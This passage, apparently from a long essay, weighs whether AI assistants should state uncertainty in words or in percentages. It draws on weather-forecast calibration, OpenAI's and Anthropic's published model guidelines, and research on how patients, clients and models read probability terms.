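Calibration studies gave the forecasters a better defense. Lichtenstein and colleagues report official data from April 1967 to March 1968, with each calibration curve based on more than 16,800 forecasts. For the nearest forecast period, the stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 3 percentage points. The meteorologist Allan Murphy credited this calibration to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities, and also noted that the forecasts came from their real work, not an experiment. Murphy and Winkler likewise concluded in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977) that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities.

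Murphy and Winkler (1974), in *Probability Forecasts*, surveyed 689 forecasters and found that impressions of how the public read the numbers affected the forecasts of about half. Some moved their forecasts toward a definite yes or no, and others toward the usual frequency of rain. An AI developer could make the same mistake by training a model to adjust its probabilities for users' likely reactions instead of stating and explaining its real estimate.

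Published numbers also let outsiders find errors. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) compared about 169,000 forecasts with what happened. When the channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. This was partly because the channel's forecasters set the numbers indirectly. They changed the description, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", and software then changed the probability to match. The channel also avoided 50% in its long-range forecasts. Of 16,815 forecasts for eight days ahead, 4,082 were for 60% and only 95 for 50%.

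*Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) scored almost 13 million forecasts from three providers and found that in most cases The Weather Channel's forecasts added no skill to those of the National Weather Service. These studies show that stating numbers doesn't guarantee calibration. Advocates want numbers anyway, because nobody could have measured these faults from forecasts of "a chance of showers".

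### Where the comparison with forecasting breaks down

A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow learns the next day whether it rained. An oncologist who estimates ten-year survival must wait ten years to find out, and a financial planner may retire before her client's savings run out. If a case settles, the lawyer may never learn whether her estimate of the client's chances at trial was reasonable.

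Some evidence suggests that feedback improves calibration. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which 14 people judged how pairs of words were related, stated their confidence, and saw their calibration results after each of five sessions. Their calibration errors fell by 48% on average. Among six people who didn't see their results, the errors grew by 36%. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give a theoretical reason. Forecasters who know all the earlier outcomes each time they make a forecast should expect to be calibrated. Without that knowledge, they can expect it only if they regard the events as independent, which is a strong condition.

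Professionals in other fields have done worse than weather forecasters. Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead (2009), in *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting*, found that doctors at an outpatient clinic overestimated their patients' chances of having pneumonia, although they were sensitive to which symptoms were more informative. Lichtenstein and colleagues concluded that most people outside weather forecasting were poorly calibrated and usually overconfident. *Probability forecasting in meteorology* describes the field as unique in having very large sets of forecasts that researchers have evaluated in detail. The weather record shows what forecasters can achieve with numbers and years of prompt feedback, but a lawyer or an AI wouldn't necessarily be calibrated after simply switching from words to percentages.

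Unlike a weather forecast, advice can also change the outcome or prevent anyone from observing it. A patient who hears that a treatment has a 30% chance of working may decline it, and then nobody learns whether it would have worked. Legal clients who hear that they have a low chance of winning may settle, so the cases that reach trial aren't typical of the cases the advisor assessed. Even an AI developer who collected every available outcome would therefore have a less complete record than a weather office.

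Even in weather forecasting, well-calibrated probabilities were sometimes only slightly more informative than the base rate. In the Philadelphia trial, forecasts for 12 to 24 hours ahead had a Brier score 41% better than that of always stating the usual frequency of rain. At 36 to 48 hours the improvement was only 5%, although the stated probabilities were still within about 4 percentage points of the observed frequencies on average. An AI's forecasts of court decisions could also be well calibrated but add little to the base rate.

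### When the number is a guess

The most common objection to giving numbers is that the number may be a guess. Wintle and colleagues note that organizations often choose words to avoid false precision and an "illusion of rigor". Advocates of numbers reply that a verbal estimate rests on the same guess but hides it. A lawyer who writes "good prospects" has also made an estimate, but her client can't question it without knowing what it is. If the lawyer writes "About 55%, but I haven't read the other side's documents", the client learns how good the lawyer thinks the chances are and why the figure might change.

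This is a good reply when the advisor has an estimate but is reluctant to state it, like the doctors in Chicago who had a survival time in mind. It is weaker when the evidence supports only a rough estimate, because "62%" is then too precise. Wider steps or a range can fix this. Stallard recommended steps of mostly 10 percentage points for forecasts up to 36 hours ahead, but 20-point steps over most of the scale for forecasts further ahead, because the trial had shown that the average forecaster couldn't make finer distinctions. An AI could follow the same rule and give "60%" where tests support that precision and "somewhere between 40% and 70%" where they don't.

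A language model can produce a percentage for almost any question, including one about a lawsuit described only by one angry client. If the model has no real estimate of her chances, the fact that "likely" would be just as baseless doesn't justify saying "65%". The AI could give the base rate for similar claims, if it has one, and label it as a base rate, or it could tell the client which facts it would need to estimate her chances.

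Advocates also assume that a guess does equal harm whether it is given as a number or in words. That assumption is wrong if a client trusts "65%" more than "likely" and so turns down a reasonable settlement that they would have accepted after hearing "likely".

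## The case for words by default, and for numbers only under conditions

AI assistants could avoid that risk by using words unless someone asks for a number. Alternatively, they could volunteer numbers, but only under certain conditions, such as having a published source. An assistant could follow parts of both policies, but the two conflict when a user asks for a number and the assistant has no good basis for one.

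### OpenAI's default

OpenAI (2025) adopted words by default in its Model Spec, a public document that describes how its models should behave. Under the version of October 27, 2025, the assistant should express uncertainty in conversational phrases such as "I think" or "it might be". It should avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless the user, or a developer building a product on OpenAI's models, explicitly asks for them. It should still mention its doubts whenever they would or should affect what the user does, and be more explicit when a mistake could cost a lot of money or cause physical harm.

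OpenAI gives each rule a level of authority, and the uncertainty rule has the weakest. A user can override such a rule without saying so, if the context makes her wishes clear. Yet the rule's sentence about percentages requires an explicit request. Suppose a client writes that she must accept or refuse a settlement by Friday and wants to know how strong her case is. She plainly needs something to compare with the offer, but she hasn't asked for a percentage, and the assistant could reasonably read the rule either way.

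Medical, legal and financial questions also fall under a rule on regulated advice. The assistant should give information but leave definitive advice to licensed professionals where they are better placed to give it, and add a short disclaimer or suggest seeing a professional. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user gets dizzy when standing up and asks what is wrong. A good answer explains that this typically comes from a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists common causes and describes when to see a doctor. A bad answer simply diagnoses the user with that condition. In another example, a user asks whether to buy a company's stock, and OpenAI counts a flat refusal as a violation. The assistant should not give a direct yes or no, but it can say that index funds suit most people better and offer to set out the arguments for and against the stock.

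The advice rule doesn't mention probabilities, and a patient's chance of recovery seems to count as information. But the rule has more authority than the one on uncertainty. Only a developer, such as a company building a legal service, can switch off the limits on advice, while users can get a percentage by asking for one.

OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec several times. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an August 2026 update removed outdated guidance for older models and added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that a larger rewrite on October 29, 2026 dropped most of the style rules. Neither source mentions the rule about percentages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the rewrite similar to the earlier text in philosophy and practice.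 But a preference for conversational phrases could easily count as a style rule, so the 2025 wording may no longer be in force. OpenAI also acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the document, and Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, present tests of how closely they do.

### Whether the default covers published rates

The rule applies to the assistant's own uncertainty, and OpenAI seems to have written it mainly for uncertainty about whether an answer is correct. The same section ranks answers from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. That ranking works for "Which drug do doctors try first?" but not for "Will it help me?", because "70%" is neither right nor wrong. However, OpenAI also lists predictions of the future among the kinds of uncertainty an assistant may face, so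 the rule appears to cover outcome probabilities too.

The section's guidance is different for uncertain quantities, where the assistant should use round numbers, words such as "about", and sometimes a range. For the number of large animal species that died out in the last ice age, for example, OpenAI accepts "100-150" but not "127".

A published success rate looks like a quantity of this kind. "In trials, this drug helped about 7 in 10 patients" describes the trials, and the assistant may have no doubt that it is true. So the most natural reading is probably that the assistant can give the patient that rate, and the saver the result of a retirement simulation, without being asked for a percentage. The client would get words, because any percentage for her lawsuit would be the assistant's own estimate.

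This distinction is harder to apply once a user supplies personal details. Suppose most patients in the trials were under 60, the patient is 82, and the assistant's estimate for her is nearer 50%. Under the rule, it can quote the 70% but should express the adjustment in words, such as "it may be less effective at your age". She then hears only the 70%, which the assistant thinks is too high for her. It would be better to give her both numbers and explain the difference, or to give neither.

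### Numbers that look calculated

OpenAI's section on uncertainty doesn't argue for using words by default. It hardly needs to for everyday questions, since someone who asks whether a restaurant opens on Mondays wants to hear "I think so, but check", and "83%" would be a strange reply. The default needs a better defense for questions about treatments, lawsuits and savings.

One defense of using words is that a number suggests that it was calculated. When a doctor tells a patient that his ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is 6%, the figure comes from equations based on other people's outcomes, and he may have watched her type in his cholesterol. A language model can write "6%" without calculating anything. Both figures look the same on a screen, whereas "I think your risk is fairly low" sounds like an opinion.

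The evidence that numbers earn this kind of unwarranted trust is mixed. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, cite research suggesting that people can take precision as a sign of expertise. But they also describe experiments by Jenkins, Harris and Lark in which participants, before learning the outcome, found forecasters about equally credible whether they called an event "unlikely", gave it a 20% chance, or gave a range of 10% to 30%. Collins and Mandel doubt that these ratings mean much, since participants had only a short scenario on which to judge the forecasters.

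An assistant can also say where a number came from. A patient who hears "about 6%, from the calculator your doctor would use" or "maybe 5% to 10%, but that's my rough guess" has a fair idea of how much to trust the number. This works only if the assistant describes its method truthfully and the patient pays attention to what it says.

### Words that recommend

Words can also suggest a decision more clearly than numbers do. Suppose a treatment works for 30% of patients. A doctor could truthfully say "there's some chance it will help" or "it's doubtful that it will help". The first phrase draws attention to success and the second to failure, and a patient who hears the first is probably more willing to try the treatment. Psychologists call this property directionality. A patient who hears only "30%" might not know whether to feel encouraged, especially if she has no idea how well other treatments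 work.

Collins and Mandel ran two experiments on how directionality affects an advisor's credibility. Jenkins and colleagues had found that when an unlikely event happened, people thought less of a forecaster who had called it "unlikely" than of one who had given a number. Those experiments included only forecasts that turned out badly, so they could not show whether people simply prefer numbers. Collins and Mandel therefore added forecasts that turned out well.

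The first experiment had 258 participants and the second had 601. Participants imagined asking a financial advisor about a company's stock. The advisor said the stock was "unlikely" or "likely" to rise substantially over the next year, or gave the chance as a number (about 20% or 70% in the first experiment, about 25% or 75% in the second). Participants then read that they had bought the stock if the probability was high, or left it alone if it was low, and that it had risen or fallen substantially. They rated how accurate the forecast was, how much credit or blame the advisor deserved, and how much they would trust the advisor in future. Collins and Mandel combined these ratings into a credibility score and found the same pattern in both experiments.

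| Forecast of a rise | What the stock did | Which advisor was more credible |
|---|---|---|
| Low probability | Rose | The one who gave a number |
| Low probability | Fell | The one who said "unlikely" |
| High probability | Rose | No clear difference |
| High probability | Fell | No clear difference |

The advisor who gave a number did not do better in every row, so people don't simply prefer numbers. Collins and Mandel's explanation is that "unlikely" sounded like a recommendation not to buy. When the stock fell, the advisor got credit for good advice. When it rose, the same advice had cost the participant money. "About a 25% chance" gave a weaker signal, so the advisor gained less credit when the stock fell and lost less when it rose. "Likely" and "about a 75% chance" both sounded like advice to buy.

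In the second experiment, participants also rated how clearly the forecast conveyed a probability and how clearly it conveyed a recommendation. Those who heard a number thought it conveyed the probability more clearly than a recommendation, while those who heard "unlikely" thought the opposite. The paper is inconsistent about whether "unlikely" conveyed a clearer recommendation than "25%" did. According to the discussion, it did, but a sentence in the results states the reverse, probably by mistake.

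Participants mostly judged the advisor by whether the implied advice had worked. Forecasts that were numerically closer to the outcome earned more credibility, whether they were given in words or numbers. But numerical accuracy made practically no difference once Collins and Mandel accounted for how clear the implied recommendation was and whether it had turned out well. An AI company that trained its models on how satisfied users were once they knew the outcome would therefore mostly reward lucky advice, in either format.

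The experiments have some weaknesses. No real money was at stake, and every participant read the same story about a possible gain, so the results may not carry over to a patient facing surgery. Only the numerical forecasts contained the word "chance", which a reviewer suggested might sound hopeful on its own. Participants in the second experiment also took "unlikely" to mean 48% on average, rather than the 25% it was supposed to match, and Collins and Mandel aren't sure why. But this misreading doesn't support the simpler explanation that participants were judging the forecasts by their accuracy. When the stock rose, an advisor whose "unlikely" meant 48% was less wrong than one who said 25%, yet participants thought him less credible.

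These results support the claim that words guide people, but Collins and Mandel see that as a reason for experts to use numbers. A recommendation hidden in a word is easy to deny, and the listener can't examine the reasons for it. They propose that experts give forecasts as numbers and, separately, advice as explicit, well-reasoned arguments. An assistant following this proposal might tell the patient, "It helps about 3 in 10 people. I'd still consider it, because the side effects are mild and you can stop after two weeks."

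Their main example is intelligence analysis, where analysts are supposed to inform policymakers without steering them. Patients often want to be steered, and a bare "30%" would serve them badly, so the proposal suits an AI only if the AI can also give the argument. OpenAI's advice rule discourages a definitive recommendation, but its uncertainty rule favors words, which can imply a recommendation anyway. A number would often be the more neutral choice in the fields where OpenAI wants its models to inform people and not decide for them.

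### One error repeated for many users

The argument for words that applies most specifically to AI concerns scale. Suppose a client could win $100,000 at trial, a trial would cost her $10,000 whether she won or lost, and the other side offers $45,000 to settle. An assistant puts her chance of winning at 65%, when 50% would be accurate. At 65%, going to trial is worth $55,000 on average, so she refuses the offer. At 50% it is worth only

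$$0.5 \times \$100{,}000 - \$10{,}000 = \$40{,}000$$

and the refusal costs her $5,000 on average. A lawyer who made this mistake would make it for her own clients. If 10,000 people in the same position relied on the same model, the mistake would cost them $50 million between them. Second opinions would also be less useful. Another lawyer might well make a different mistake, but a client who asks the same model again, or asks it through a different company's app, is likely to get the same one.

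The assistant could still make the shared error in words, by telling all 10,000 clients that they have "good prospects". Words reduce the error's effect somewhat, because readers attach different numbers to the same phrase. But some clients will take it to mean 50% and others 80%, so the vagueness helps some by luck and makes things worse for others. A repeated numerical error is also easier to find and correct, for the reasons that advocates of scoring give. Scale is therefore a weak reason to prefer words permanently and a much better reason to hold back a number until somebody has tested it, as some of the conditional proposals would require.

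### Conditions for giving a number

People who want numbers only under conditions propose different conditions, which solve different problems. The table applies each one to the three recurring questions. It assumes that the patient's treatment is common and well studied, and that the client is suing under a new law that no court has interpreted.

| Condition | The patient's treatment | The client's lawsuit | The saver's retirement |
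|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first what the person wants to know | Useful, since she may not want the odds | Adds little if she has an offer to consider | Useful, since the answer depends on his spending |
| Use only a validated calculator or a named base rate | Allows a number | Allows no number | Allows a number only on a loose reading of "validated" |
| Pair a word with the number | "Usually, in about 7 of 10 patients" | Doesn't supply a number | "Probably, about 80%" |
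| Give a range | Fairly narrow | Perhaps too wide to use | Shows the effect of different assumptions |

**Asking first.** In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should act. Claude should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has, and should generally avoid being deliberately vague, although it may openly decline to answer. In one of Anthropic's examples, a person with a difficult diagnosis may want to explore it without hearing how likely a treatment is to succeed. Claude may need to find out gently what that person wants to know.

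This approach leaves the choice between words and percentages to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz describes a similar but broader contrast, in which OpenAI relies on rules for action and Anthropic emphasizes character. The warning against vagueness would still be a reason not to tell the client she has "good prospects" just to avoid giving a definite answer.

Asking patients whether they want the odds is a sensible way to protect those who don't, and it takes only one extra message. But if the assistant asks "Would you like to know the success rate?" only when the rate is poor, users will learn to dread the question, so it should ask when the rate is good too. Asking also doesn't show whether the assistant's number is reliable, since a client may want a percentage for a lawsuit that nobody can assess.

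A stricter proposal would let the assistant give a number only if it came from a validated calculator, meaning one tested against real outcomes, or from a base rate for a group that the assistant names. This addresses the worry that people will assume a method produced the number, because one always would have. The assistant could run the PREVENT equations for a patient's heart risk, or quote the success rate from a large trial and describe who took part.

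The saver is a harder case because it will be decades before anyone can compare his retirement software's forecasts with outcomes, and the forecasts depend on assumed investment returns. A strict rule would forbid the "80%" that planners routinely give, but a looser one could allow it if the assistant stated the assumptions.

No calculator covers the client's novel lawsuit, and it has no obvious group of similar cases. The assistant could quote the success rate for all civil claims, but that might have little to do with hers. If it applies the condition consistently, it can't call her prospects "good" either, because the word would express an estimate without an approved source. It can only use something like the "unclear" label that legal aid officials use and explain what would make an estimate possible.

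The condition may also exclude good numbers. The forecasters in the Weather Bureau's Philadelphia trial relied partly on judgment, and they were well calibrated. A looser condition would let an assistant give its own estimates for any type of question on which it had done well in tests. The model would then need the same validation as a calculator, including new tests whenever the developer replaced it.

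**Pairing words with numbers.** The assistant could give both, as in "it usually helps, in about 7 of 10 patients". The number conveys the size of the chance, and the word helps people who aren't comfortable with percentages. Experiments would have to show how well people understand the combination. The choice of word still matters, because "some chance, about 30%" encourages a patient to try the treatment, while "doubtful, about 30%" discourages it. An assistant that wants to recommend the treatment would do better to recommend it openly and give its reasons. Pairing doesn't help with the novel lawsuit, because it changes only how the assistant presents a number it already has.

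A range can show how much an estimate depends on things nobody knows. An advisor might tell the saver "65% to 85%, depending mainly on how well stocks do." That is more honest than "80%", and the saver can still see that his plan is reasonable but not safe. Jenkins and colleagues found that when an unlikely event happened, forecasters who had given a range kept the same advantage in credibility over those who had said "unlikely" as forecasters who had given a single number did. So an advisor may not need to give a falsely precise number to be believed.

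Ranges are harder to check, however. If an assistant tells 100 clients that their chance of winning is 40% to 70%, anything from 40 to 70 wins would be consistent with what it said. An assistant could protect its record by making every range wide, much as a lawyer can protect hers by saying "a fair chance". For the novel lawsuit, the honest range might be 10% to 90%, and the client would learn little from it except that nobody knows the odds.

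### When the user has to ask

Under OpenAI's default, people get numbers if they request them, which favors users who know to ask. A client who used to work in insurance will probably ask for a percentage because she has seen people value claims that way. Someone suing for the first time may not realize that she can get an estimate or that it would help her judge an offer. She gets the vaguer answer, although she may need more help. Cancer patients face a similar problem with human doctors, since the oncologists in the study described earlier were far more explicit when the patient or a relative asked.

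The assistant can reduce this unfairness by offering to give a number. It might say, "I can give you a rough percentage, which would help you compare the settlement with going to trial." An inexperienced client then learns that a number is available and why she might want it, and she can still refuse. This keeps most of the advantages of using words by default, and for a patient it comes close to what Anthropic suggests.

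If the client with the novel lawsuit accepts the offer, the assistant still has to come up with a number. OpenAI's rule would allow one because she has asked, but the stricter proposal would not, because the number would have no source. Neither result is very satisfactory. If the assistant says "50%" because it has no information, she may think it has weighed her case and found it evenly balanced. If it refuses, she still has to answer the other side by Friday and may rely on a more hopeful guess of her own.

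The assistant can give her a different number that requires no forecast. With $100,000 at stake, $10,000 in costs and an offer of $45,000, a trial is worth more on average than the settlement only if her chance of winning is above 55%. She can then ask a lawyer who has read the documents whether her chance is higher than that.

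## Whether people understand words or numbers better

A client weighing a settlement offer may need to know whether her chance of winning is above or below 55%. If her lawyer says only that she has "good prospects", she has to guess what percentage the lawyer meant. Researchers have studied such guesses since the 1960s, mostly by asking people what number a word stands for. More recently, some have asked AI models the same question.

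Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of lay people, which covered 145 verbal probabilities. On average, people took "rare" to mean 10%, "common" 59%, "probable" 70% and "very likely" 84%. Study averages ranged from 7% to 21% for "rare" and from 34% to 71% for "common". Individual answers varied far more, from 0% to 80% for "rare" and from 10% to 100% for "common".

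Most patients should understand that a "common" outcome is more likely than a "rare" one, since people put the two words at 59% and 10% on average. Andreadis and colleagues conclude that a patient will not necessarily get this order right, but they probably overstate the problem. The individual ranges come from only four studies, and one careless participant can widen a range. Words are less useful for finer distinctions. People put "very common" at 60% on average, almost the same as "common", so a patient comparing two drugs could easily miss the difference.

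### European drug labels

Drug leaflets in Europe use a translation table for side effects that the European Commission proposed in 1998. The table below compares the official meanings with the averages that Andreadis and colleagues calculated for lay people.

| Label term | Official meaning | What people think it means, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Very common | 10% or more | 60% |
| Common | 1% to under 10% | 59% |
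| Uncommon | 0.1% to under 1% | 18% |
| Rare | 0.01% to under 0.1% | 10% |

A patient who reads in a leaflet that a side effect is "rare" tends to think it is at least 100 times as likely as the leaflet means. In two studies with a total of 1,053 participants, about 70% of estimates fell outside the official range.

Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues (2014), in *Words or numbers?*, pooled ten randomized trials of these label terms. Participants read a short drug leaflet that gave the frequency of side effects in either words or numbers, then estimated the chance of having one. On average, those who read "common" gave estimates 35 percentage points higher than those who read the corresponding number. For "rare", the difference was 10 points.

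Asking for a percentage gives an unfair advantage to people who have just read one, since they can repeat it. A reader might understand "rare" well enough to make a sensible decision without being able to put a number on it. But in the trials, people who read words rather than numbers also rated the side effect as more likely on a six-point scale and were less willing to take the drug, so the misreading wasn't just a problem with translating words into percentages.

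The trials show that the Commission's terms exaggerate risk, not that words in general do. Two groups of British researchers ran all ten trials, and they tested only those terms. If a drug gave 60% of patients a headache, "common" would describe that quite well. The Commission's mistake was to use it for 5%. Better words might not solve the problem for small risks, however. Büchter and colleagues cite a study in which patients took even "almost never" to mean about 10%, so English may have no everyday phrase that makes people think of 1 in 1,000.

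Numbers worked better than words in these trials, but only 9% to 50% of the people who read a number gave the correct probability afterward, and many guessed too high. Some may have understood the leaflet but assumed that they were more prone to side effects than other people. An AI that tells a patient "5 in 100" could reduce that error by asking whether anything makes her think her own risk is different.

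### Where the evidence is strong and where it is weak

The largest effort to grade this research is an American project called Making Numbers Meaningful. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) reports that the project drew 1,119 findings from 316 papers. The reviewers call evidence "strong" only if at least two credible findings largely agree.

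*How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) covers tests of whether people can find a probability in a text, remember it, compare it with others or calculate with it. These are the skills most people would call understanding. Only six of the 218 findings compared words with numbers, so there is surprisingly little direct evidence on which people understand better.

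There is much more evidence on how large or worrying a probability seems. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that the terms used on European drug labels make side effects seem more likely than the matching numbers do. They also found strong evidence that other words change people's impressions, but in a direction that is hard to predict. An AI developer therefore can't correct for the effect by, say, always choosing a milder word.

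The evidence on decisions is harder to assess, partly because the second review is inconsistent about it. One of its tables rates the evidence that words affect people's intentions more than numbers do as strong, because eight of ten findings pointed that way. But according to the abstract, only three features of a message had moderate or strong evidence of affecting intentions or behavior, and the choice between words and numbers isn't one of them. Several of the eight findings used the European terms, so they may show only that people avoid a drug after overestimating its side effects. Most studies also asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did.

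Both reviews support a general preference for having a number, though the later one leaves more doubt about how stable that preference is. Andreadis and colleagues report that in 10 of 12 samples, most people preferred numbers, either alone or combined with words. The abstract of the second 2025 review, by many of the same researchers, calls the evidence on preferences weak, but it is describing preferences among words, numbers and graphics together. On just words versus numbers, the review rates the evidence as moderate. Eight of 13 findings favored numbers or numbers with words, three showed no difference and two favored words. The later review also set aside some small studies that the earlier one had counted.

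"Numbers, alone or combined with words" also combines two different preferences. In one sample of 210 cancer patients, 38% wanted both numbers and words, 28% wanted only words and 16% wanted only numbers. Andreadis and colleagues correctly count this as a majority for numbers, but an AI that gave these patients only percentages would have pleased fewer of them than one that used only words.

### Numeracy and the form of the number

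Some patients find percentages hard to use, as doctors fear. If words helped people with low numeracy (little skill with figures such as percentages) more than numbers did, an AI might have to adapt its answers to the user. Neither Andreadis and colleagues nor the 2025 reviews could determine whether words help these people more, because too few comparable studies recorded participants' numeracy. Andreadis and colleagues cite research in which less numerate people had a weaker preference for numbers, but this doesn't show that words inform them better, because someone who dislikes percentages can still be misled by a word like "common".

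The way an advisor writes a number also affects people's impressions of it. In 16 of 22 findings that Ancker and colleagues assessed, a chance seemed larger or more worrying when written as "1 in 20" than as "5%" or "5 in 100". The "1 in" form also makes comparison harder, because a patient has to notice that 1 in 25 is less than 1 in 20. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found strong evidence that people calculate differences more easily from rates such as "4 in 100" and "5 in 100". Percentages and rates out of 100 seem to give people the same impression of size, so an AI can use either.

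Whole numbers are better than decimals. In a large study that Ancker and colleagues rate highly, people remembered a cancer risk best when it was given as a whole percentage, and each extra decimal place made it harder to recall. An AI that rounds "5.37%" to "5%" makes the number easier to remember and avoids false precision.

The number should also come with the group and time period it applies to. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for people who design patient leaflets and decision tools, recommends "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes" over "The chance of developing diabetes is 10%", which leaves out both.

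Accurate numbers can still push someone toward a decision. People are more likely to choose a therapy if they hear that 90% of patients survive than if they hear that 10% die, and Ancker and colleagues rate the evidence for this as strong. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025) found that people respond more strongly when they hear that a drug "cuts the risk in half" than when they hear that it "lowers the risk by 2 percentage points", even though both can describe a drop from 4% to 2%. Numbers can therefore carry hidden recommendations, as Collins and Mandel found that words such as "unlikely" do. An AI can reduce this effect by giving the risk both with and without the drug, as in "of 100 people like you, about 4 would have a stroke without the drug and 2 with it".

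### Translation tables and paired formats

A table that translates probability words into numerical ranges could give advisors the convenience of words and the precision of numbers, but only if readers use it. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested such a table with 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Participants first saw a list of probability words that NATO intelligence analysts use. In the full version, "likely" stands for 60% to 90% and "unlikely" for 10% to 40%. They then read an analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive or die. The forecast gave the word, the range, or both, and participants estimated the probability that the analyst meant.

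These are the results for the participants who saw the full table.

| Form of the forecast | Best estimate fell in the intended range |
|---|---|
| "Likely" or "unlikely" | 40% |
| The word with its range | 69% |
| The range alone | 69% |

Everyone in these three groups had just seen the correct answer. They could look at the table again before answering, and about half did. Looking again helped those who read only a word, but they still did worse than people who had the range in front of them. Removing the numbers from the table made no clear difference to the best estimates of those who read only a word, which suggests that many people ignored the numbers when they were there.

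More than a third of those who read only a word put the probability at about 50%, whether the word was "likely" or "unlikely". The forecast was about half the civilians, which may have confused some of them, but people in the other groups read the same scenario and seldom answered 50%. About 11% of the word group gave 50% as their best estimate and as both the lowest and the highest probability the analyst could have meant. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people, who were no less numerate than the rest, couldn't connect the word with a number at all.

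Even though the numerical range stayed on the screen while participants answered, 31% gave an estimate outside it. More numerate participants tended to do better, though the link was modest. So an AI can't assume that a user has understood a number just because it has stated it.

Earlier experiments also found that putting the number in the sentence worked better than publishing a separate table. Mandel and Irwin describe tests in which Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from the UN climate panel's reports. Readers came closer to the intended meaning when a numerical range followed each probability word than when they only had access to the table, and a later version in 24 countries and 17 languages had similar results. Wintle and colleagues tested the US intelligence agencies' table online with 924 people, and putting numbers beside the words again worked best. But these tests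 had no group that saw only numbers, so they couldn't show whether the words contributed anything.

Adding a word to the number didn't help in Mandel and Irwin's experiment, and in some others it did harm. They describe a study by Knapp and colleagues in which people read about the side effects of a cancer treatment. Some saw "up to 1 in 10", while others saw the same figure next to "common". Both groups overestimated the risk, but the second overestimated it much more. The results probably differ because some words fit their numbers better than others. People already take "likely" to mean about 72%, which is inside NATO's range. They take "common" to mean 59%, far more than 1 in 10, so it pulls their estimates upward.

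Not every study finds this harm. *A systematic review of factors associated with side‐effect expectations from medical interventions* covers two studies that compared words and numbers together with numbers alone. One had mixed results, and the other found no evidence of a difference. Two others found that words alone raised expectations of side effects more than words and numbers together. Adding a number to a verbal description therefore seems safer than the reverse.

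The order of words and numbers may also matter. The European guidance document *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". People gave more weight to whichever part came first. With "unlikely" first, more people picked outcomes at or beyond the end of the possible range, as if the event would hardly ever happen. With the number first, their answers fell about evenly above and below the correct one. An AI that uses both should probably put the number first, as in "about 20%, so it's unlikely".

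### "Good prospects" and a settlement offer

Researchers have studied legal phrases less than medical ones. Rothkopf, whose firm funds lawsuits, surveyed lawyers and people who use legal advice and received 250 responses. Respondents put "significant likelihood" anywhere from below 25% to nearly 100%. People who receive advice tended to attach higher percentages to the phrases than lawyers did, which is worrying because it makes clients overconfident. In Rothkopf's example, a lawyer writes "good prospects" to mean 55%, but the client understands 73%.

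Suppose that client has a claim worth $500,000. Taking it to trial will cost her $100,000 whether she wins or loses, and the other side offers $200,000 to settle. At the lawyer's 55%, a trial is worth

$$0.55 \times \$500{,}000 - \$100{,}000 = \$175{,}000$$

on average, so she should take the offer unless she is happy to gamble. At the 73% she has understood, it is worth

$$0.73 \times \$500{,}000 - \$100{,}000 = \$265{,}000$$

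and she should refuse. If the lawyer's estimate is right, refusing costs her $25,000 on average. It also leaves her with a 45% chance of being $100,000 poorer when she could have been $200,000 richer. Neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning. They have put different numbers on the same two words.

Rothkopf doesn't explain how he derived the 55% and 73%, and the gap between a typical lawyer and a typical client may be smaller. But the example would still work with a smaller gap, because the two choices are equally good at 60%. A client who took her lawyer's words to mean 62% would also reject an offer that she should accept if her lawyer's estimate of 55% is right.

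Under the legal aid rules in England and Wales, a "good" chance starts at 60%, so a lawyer who followed them wouldn't have used the word for a 55% chance. The client would still have needed to know the rule, and Mandel and Irwin's results suggest that even showing it to her might not have been enough. Writing "about 55%" would avoid the problem.

### How AI models interpret the same words

An AI advisor can misread a probability word that a user quotes, as well as choose one that the user misreads. To study how models interpret these words, Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (*Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, 2025) asked four models in March 2025, as a patient might, what ten of them mean. Each model got 800 prompts. Some described a severe condition and others a mild one, and some sounded anxious.

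The models often gave no number. ChatGPT-4o gave none in 94% of its answers, Gemini 2.0 in 93%, Grok 2.0 in 76% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%. Anxious wording raised the odds of an answer without a number more than fourfold, and a severe condition raised them more than threefold. Answers to anxious questions were also 69% longer, yet worried patients were less likely to learn what the word meant. Perhaps some of them wanted reassurance more than a percentage, but the models had no way to identify them.

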